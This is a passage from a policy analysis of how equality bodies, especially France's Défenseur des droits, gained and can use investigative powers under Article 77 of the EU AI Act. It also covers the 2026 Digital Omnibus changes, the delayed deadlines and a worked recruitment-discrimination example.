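The dates fit. Equinet's *Horizontal issues* page dates its recommendations to 11 July 2023. The Council's paper of 10 July does not list Article 64 among the provisions that negotiators had discussed. According to the September paper, negotiators prepared the article in technical meetings after their session of 18 July. The phrases thus entered the compromise between 18 July and 25 September, at least a week after Equinet published them.

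Either phrase alone could be a coincidence, but both are in the same places in the same sentence, so a negotiator probably used Equinet's draft, directly or through someone else. The Council of the European Union gives the "Council Mandate" as the origin of the compromise text, but neither phrase is in the Council's column. The label presumably refers to the version the negotiators started from, and it does not identify who proposed the additions.

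The evidence points to Equinet more than to the Défenseur des droits. Equinet's *Artificial Intelligence and Equality* lists Valérie Fontaine, an official at the French institution, as moderator of the network's working group on AI. This shows that the Défenseur des droits took part in the network's work on AI, but not that it drafted the amendment. Its second opinion appeared only in September 2023, when the technical talks on the article were already far advanced or finished.

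The gain was also small. Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler describe the changes to this article as minor additions that clarify and strengthen it. A readable file will save an equality body time, but nobody disputed its right to demand the file. The Act leaves out most of Equinet's other original wording, including a role for equality bodies in training regulators and a mention, in the preamble, of the new directives on those bodies' resources.

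### Other explanations for the result

Much of what equality bodies welcomed in 2024 was already in the Commission's April 2021 draft, including the technical tests and access to documents. Equinet had contributed to the consultation on the Commission's 2020 White Paper, so it may have had earlier influence, but that would be separate from any effect of the 2022 and 2023 campaign and would need its own evidence.

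Other parts of the Act come from the text the Council had written by December 2022: Recital 157, which protects the powers and independence of equality bodies; the explicit mention of non-discrimination in Article 77; and the broad right to complain. The Défenseur des droits had published the joint opinion about six months earlier, and Equinet intended its 2022 paper to inform amendments in both institutions. The timing makes influence possible, but there is no match in wording as close as the one in Article 77.

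The impact assessment and the right to an explanation came from Parliament, which adopted them on 14 June 2023, before Equinet published its amendments. Equinet asked negotiators to keep both provisions. Parliament also wrote the duty to "fully cooperate" with equality bodies, one of the two demands met in full.

In Human Rights Watch's *EU Artificial Intelligence Regulation Should Protect People's Rights* (2023), 150 civil society organisations also called for impact assessments, effective remedies and bans on discriminatory surveillance. They issued their statement on 12 July, the day after Equinet's. Support from public authorities may have helped Parliament defend these provisions against the governments, but nobody can isolate Equinet's contribution because so many organisations wanted the same things.

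### How Equinet and legal scholars judged the text

Equinet was more positive about the finished Act than it had been about the negotiations, which it said had "partially fallen short" on equality. For a conference in December 2024, Equinet (2024) counted 48 references to equality or discrimination in the Act, but acknowledged that the Act had "blind spots". Many of the references are in the preamble, so the count is a poor guide to what anyone can enforce. Equinet also described discrimination as central to the definition of systemic risk, but the definition in Article 3(65) refers to fundamental rights in general, and discrimination appears only in an explanatory recital.

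In Amnesty International's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), a coalition of digital, human rights and social justice groups was harsher, criticising "many missed opportunities" to protect rights, including equality and non-discrimination.

Legal scholars mostly consider these powers useful, but think their value depends on the institutions that hold them. Xenidis expects that equality bodies could play a major part in enforcing the Act against algorithmic discrimination. She also points out that when a provider follows the Act's technical standards, its high-risk system is presumed to meet the Act's requirements, but not to comply with discrimination law. The employer in the recruitment example could still lose a discrimination case over software that met every standard.

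In *The role of European equality bodies to address algorithmic discrimination*, Capellà Ricart (2024) considers equality bodies best placed to protect victims because they can gather information from many people and, in some countries, issue binding decisions or bring cases in their own name. She adds that they need independence, technical staff and money, which they do not always have. Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler similarly question whether national authorities are ready to use their new powers. They also expect people seeking redress to face a confusing choice between authorities with different procedures.

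## What can the Défenseur des droits do with these powers today?

As of December 2026, the Défenseur des droits investigates suspect algorithms much as it did before the AI Act, using its own powers under French law. Article 77 has applied since 2 August 2026, but recruitment software, school admissions systems and benefit tools do not have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements until December 2027 at the earliest. France has also not yet passed the law that would empower the regulators who must now handle Article 77 requests.

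### The French list and the French regulators

The Article 77 powers belong to public bodies that supervise or enforce EU law on fundamental rights, including non-discrimination. Each member state had to identify these bodies and publish a list by 2 November 2024 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 77*). As France's equality body, the Défenseur des droits fits the description and very probably belongs on the French list, but whether and when it was listed remains unconfirmed. If it was left off, it might still have the powers, since the article gives them to every body that meets the description. But the omission would give a reluctant regulator an easy reason to refuse its requests.

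The enforcement scheme that the French government presented in September 2025 is a separate matter. It divides market surveillance among more than a dozen authorities, and the Défenseur des droits is not one of them. For the uses that concern an equality body, the division is fairly simple:

| Use | Market surveillance authority |
|---|---|
| Recruitment and management of workers | CNIL |
| Education | CNIL |
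| Vocational training | DGCCRF, the consumer protection and competition directorate |
| Essential public and private services | CNIL, except financial services |
| Financial services from financial institutions | ACPR, the banking and insurance supervisor |
| Biometrics, policing and border control | CNIL |

Most requests from the Défenseur des droits would therefore go to the CNIL. The two institutions were partners in the 2020 declaration on algorithms, which should make cooperation easier. But the CNIL's expertise is in data protection, and the Défenseur des droits argued in 2021 that data protection law misses a good deal of discrimination.

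The scheme depends on Parliament, which has been slow. A note to an amendment in the Assemblée nationale gave 2 August 2025 as the deadline for a law defining the authorities' powers. That summer the government had a draft bill with an article on the AI Act, according to an opinion by the telecoms regulator Arcep. It was one of the omnibus bills, known as DDADUE, that France regularly uses to adapt national law to EU rules.

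When a Senate committee examined the bill on 4 February 2026, its Article 24 still named no authorities. The Sénat's *Ddadue 2026* (2026) explains that the government was to add them later by amendment, and that the committee insisted on senators having the chance to debate the choice in plenary. The Sénat then adopted the bill at first reading, but Parliament as a whole did not. By 3 December 2026, the government had introduced a second bill, of 52 articles, that also covers the AI Act, according to actuEL DJ's *Un nouveau Dadue, au contenu riche et à l’avenir incertain*; the official file, Vie publique's *Projet de loi portant diverses dispositions d’adaptation au droit de l’Union européenne*, is dated 25 November. France is thus sixteen months late, and the CNIL's role in supervising recruitment software is still a government plan.

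### Requests now go through the regulator

Under the 2024 wording of Article 77, a rights body could request documentation on Annex III systems and had only to inform the market surveillance authority that it had done so. Nothing prevented it from requesting the documentation directly from the software company. Under the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the rights body now asks the market surveillance authority, which must grant access and, "where necessary and without undue delay", request the material from the provider or deployer.

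The new paragraph is also broader than the old one, because it covers information as well as documentation and no longer mentions Annex III. The Défenseur des droits could, for example, ask about an AI component in a medical device, or about an emotion-recognition tool that an employer uses in breach of the Act's ban. This closes part of the gap that Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler criticised. General-purpose models probably remain out of reach, because the Commission supervises them and no national authority holds their files. The right to request a technical test still covers only high-risk systems.

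When the legislators rewrote the text, they kept both of Equinet's phrases from July 2023 and added that the material must come in a "machine-readable format by electronic means". This matters because an investigator who receives 1,000 application records as a spreadsheet can calculate interview rates in minutes, while doing so from scanned pages might take weeks.

The power covers information "created or maintained from the relevant market surveillance authority", which is not quite grammatical and might mean only what the authority already has in its files. A wider reading is better, because under the next paragraph the authority is expected to obtain material from companies. However, it is unclear from that paragraph who decides when obtaining it is "necessary".

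A further paragraph requires market surveillance authorities and rights bodies to cooperate closely and assist each other, including by exchanging information. The CNIL could, for instance, ask the Défenseur des droits whether it has received several complaints about the same product.

### The dispute over the new route

In recital 36, the European Parliament and Council present the change as a clarification that reinforces cooperation. There is a reasonable practical case for it, since the regulator can collect a technical file once and the company does not have to answer several authorities separately. The regulator also has staff who can read such a file, and it can penalise a company that supplies false information. Some equality bodies have no investigative powers, and they may benefit more from a regulator that must obtain the documents than from a right they cannot enforce.

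Equinet and ENNHRI disagreed in a joint statement on 12 March 2026, while the Omnibus was still under negotiation. The next day, the Dutch human rights institute, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, sent the statement to its national senate with its *Inbreng College op mondeling overleg Omnibus Digitaal en Omnibus AI* (2026). The networks warned that requiring rights bodies to go through the regulator would cause delay, give regulators more work, let them filter what they passed on, and make rights bodies dependent on their capacity and willingness to act.

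The networks' legal objection was that a rule allowing access only through another authority could conflict with Article 8 of Directive 2024/1499, which requires member states to give equality bodies effective rights of access to the information they need to establish whether discrimination has occurred. This directive and Directive 2024/1500, which deals with equality between women and men at work, date from May 2024 and set minimum standards for the independence, resources and powers of equality bodies. Member states had until 19 June 2026 to put them into national law.

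The legislators dealt with that objection better than with the others. The new Article 77 preserves rights bodies' existing powers, and recital 36 confirms that these include any power to request information directly from companies. Article 77 doesn't give that power to an equality body that lacks it under national law. But in that case the state is at fault for not applying the directive, and the Omnibus doesn't prevent the state from applying it.

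The regulation does less to address the practical concerns. The phrase "without undue delay" sets no deadline, though the legislators could have set one, as they did elsewhere in the regulation by giving the AI Office four months to tell a national regulator whether it will act on a request. No provision lets a rights body check that it has received everything the regulator obtained. The networks had also objected to the vague phrase "subject to the conditions specified in this Article", which remains in the text. They had wanted the language on mutual assistance moved to a recital, but it stayed in the article, with an added protection for the independence of both sides.

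On other parts of the Omnibus, the networks had mixed results:

- **Registration.** The Commission wanted to stop requiring providers to register systems that they exempt from the high-risk category under Article 6(3). The networks replied that affected people and rights bodies would then find it almost impossible to check the exemptions. The final text keeps registration. Providers must still state which ground they rely on, but no longer have to summarise their reasons in the public database.
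- **Sensitive data.** New Article 4a lets deployers, and providers of systems that are not high-risk, process data such as ethnic origin to detect and correct bias. The networks broadly supported this if the existing safeguards remained, and they did, including the test of strict necessity. An employer may now have a legal basis for measuring a gap between groups, but Article 4a does not oblige anyone to look for one.
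- **Timing.** The networks asked for the original date of 2 August 2026, or as little delay as possible. They got neither.

### The new dates

Under the final regulation, the high-risk requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in Annex III, including those for recruitment, education and access to benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The Commission had proposed that the requirements start once it confirmed that technical standards and guidance were ready, and on these dates at the latest.

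The legislators justified the delay on the grounds that the standards and national authorities were late. Equinet and ENNHRI had argued that the standards are voluntary and only make it easier to show compliance, and that the Commission could have issued its own specifications in the meantime. Their argument is strongest for duties that need little technical standardisation, such as telling applicants that an employer uses AI to assess them. It is weaker for testing a system's accuracy, because companies and regulators need to agree on how to measure it.

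The exemption for older systems may matter more than the sixteen-month delay. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. Recital 39 extends this exemption to further copies of the same type and model. If a company sells its recruitment software to one employer in November 2027, it can sell the same version to hundreds of others in 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements. Software changes often, so the exemption's effect will depend largely on which updates count as significant.

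Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not they change, but private employers' systems have no final deadline. The Act's bans, such as the one on inferring emotions at work, apply to both old and new systems.

### A complaint about recruitment software

Suppose a rejected minority applicant from the invented recruitment example turns to the Défenseur des droits in December 2026. The rejection arrived at night, four minutes after the application, so the applicant suspects that software made the decision.

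1. **The complaint.** It costs nothing, and the applicant does not have to prove discrimination. The timing of the email and a CV that matches the job description may be enough to start an inquiry.
2. **The employer's records.** Under the 2011 organic law, the institution can demand the selection criteria, the software settings and all 1,000 applications with their outcomes. If the employer ignores the request, the institution can set a deadline and then ask an urgent-applications judge to order a response.
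3. **The gap.** The records show who got an interview but not the applicants' origin. Investigators could estimate it from surnames, at the cost of some accuracy. If they put 50 minority applicants in the majority group and 50 majority applicants in the minority group, and these errors have nothing to do with schools, the measured interview rates would be about 18% and 25%. The true rates are 15% and 26%, so the method would hide almost a third of the gap.
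4. **A test from outside.** The institution could also send fictitious applications. The usual method of changing only the name would find nothing here, so the testers would have to vary the school.
5. **The justification.** A gap of 15% to 26% among 1,000 applicants would arise by chance only about once in a thousand times. That should be enough to shift the burden of proof, and the employer would then have to justify the preference for certain schools.
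6. **The outcome.** The institution can recommend compensation or a change of software and, if the applicant sues, submit its findings to the employment tribunal. It cannot order the employer to stop using the software.

The AI Act adds very little to this in December 2026. The applicant or the institution may complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85, but the CNIL is still waiting for the law that would give it that role. An Article 77 request would meet the same obstacle, and would probably produce few documents because the supplier does not yet have to keep the technical file that the Act will require. The position would be different if the software scored the applicant's emotions in a video interview, because the Act has prohibited that practice since February 2025.

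Now move the complaint to 2028, and suppose that the software first came onto the market that year. The institution keeps all its existing powers and gains several others:

| What the case needs | French law, available now | Added by the AI Act for new systems, from 2 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| The employer's records | Direct demand, with help from a judge | The system's logs, through the CNIL |
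| The supplier's technical file | Request to the supplier, on a less certain legal basis | Access through the CNIL, including the supplier's bias measurements |
| A test | Fictitious applications | A technical test of the software, organised by the CNIL |
| An explanation for the applicant | Notice of selection methods under the Labour Code | An account of the software's role in the decision |
| Correction | Recommendations, publicity and court observations | An order from the CNIL to correct or withdraw the software |

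The second row is probably the most valuable. The organic law is aimed mainly at the person or company accused of discrimination. In this case that is the employer, who may know almost nothing about how the ranking works. The supplier knows more, but may be in another country and can say it rejected nobody.

The route becomes longer if the same company or corporate group makes both the recruitment software and the general-purpose model it runs on. In such cases, the Omnibus gives the EU's AI Office exclusive responsibility for the supplier, while the CNIL would remain responsible for the employer. To get the supplier investigated, the Défenseur des droits might have to persuade the CNIL to send the AI Office a reasoned request through the DGCCRF, France's single point of contact. The AI Office then has four months to say whether it will act. Large AI developers increasingly sell finished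 products as well as models, so this could become common.

If the employer in 2028 uses a version that was already on sale in 2026, most of the right-hand column does not apply, and the Défenseur des droits must rely on the powers it already has today under French law.

### Job advertisements and public services

The Défenseur des droits has already used these powers against Facebook. In October 2025 it concluded that Facebook's system for distributing job advertisements discriminated indirectly on grounds of sex. The campaign group Global Witness had bought advertisements for various jobs without asking Facebook to favour men or women, but the system showed mechanic jobs mostly to men and childcare jobs mostly to women. Global Witness and two French women's organisations, the Fondation des femmes and Femmes ingénieures, then brought a complaint.

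Unlike a rejected job applicant, the complainants could observe the pattern without the source code, by placing advertisements and checking who saw them. The Défenseur des droits recommended that Meta, Facebook's owner, distribute job advertisements without discrimination. Meta disputed the finding.

Targeted job advertising is on the Act's high-risk list, so a similar case might one day lead to a binding order. That order would come from the AI Office rather than the CNIL, because the Omnibus also makes the AI Office exclusively responsible for AI systems built into very large online platforms, a category that includes Facebook. The European Parliament and Council give the AI Office the powers and responsibilities of a market surveillance authority for these systems, so it probably has to answer Article 77 requests too. But Article 77 does not mention the AI Office, and the Défenseur des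 droits may have to argue that it applies.

In public services, the institution has concentrated on existing rights. French administrative law requires public bodies to tell people when an individual decision relies on an algorithm and, on request, to explain the algorithm's main rules. In a November 2024 report on algorithms and AI in public services, the Défenseur des droits examined whether people could rely in practice on two safeguards, transparency and human involvement. Human involvement is only nominal if an official confirms every result on the screen. Someone refused a benefit is still in a better position than a rejected job applicant, because the administration already owes them an explanation. The right to an explanation is especially important because older public-sector systems have until August 2030 to comply with the Act.

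### The institution under François-Noël Buffet

How often the institution takes on such cases depends partly on its head. President Macron proposed François-Noël Buffet, then a senator for the conservative party Les Républicains, on 7 July 2026 (Élysée, *Proposition de nomination de François-Noël Buffet en qualité de Défenseur des droits*, 2026). A parliamentary vote confirmed the nomination on 21 July (Clavier, *Défenseur des droits*, 2026).

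Buffet's relations with the staff soon became difficult. *Un défenseur des droits non désiré et discret* (Dufaut, 2026) reported in November that the institution's unions had written an internal letter criticising Buffet's silence about what they called unprecedented repression of protests by secondary-school pupils. That dispute did not concern algorithms, and Buffet does not appear to have set out a general position on AI. However, the November 2026 call to remove the school-of-origin criterion from Parcoursup continues the institution's earlier position on indirect discrimination. Buffet's six-year term runs until 2032 and covers both the start of the high-risk requirements in December 2027 and the 2030 deadline for public authorities.
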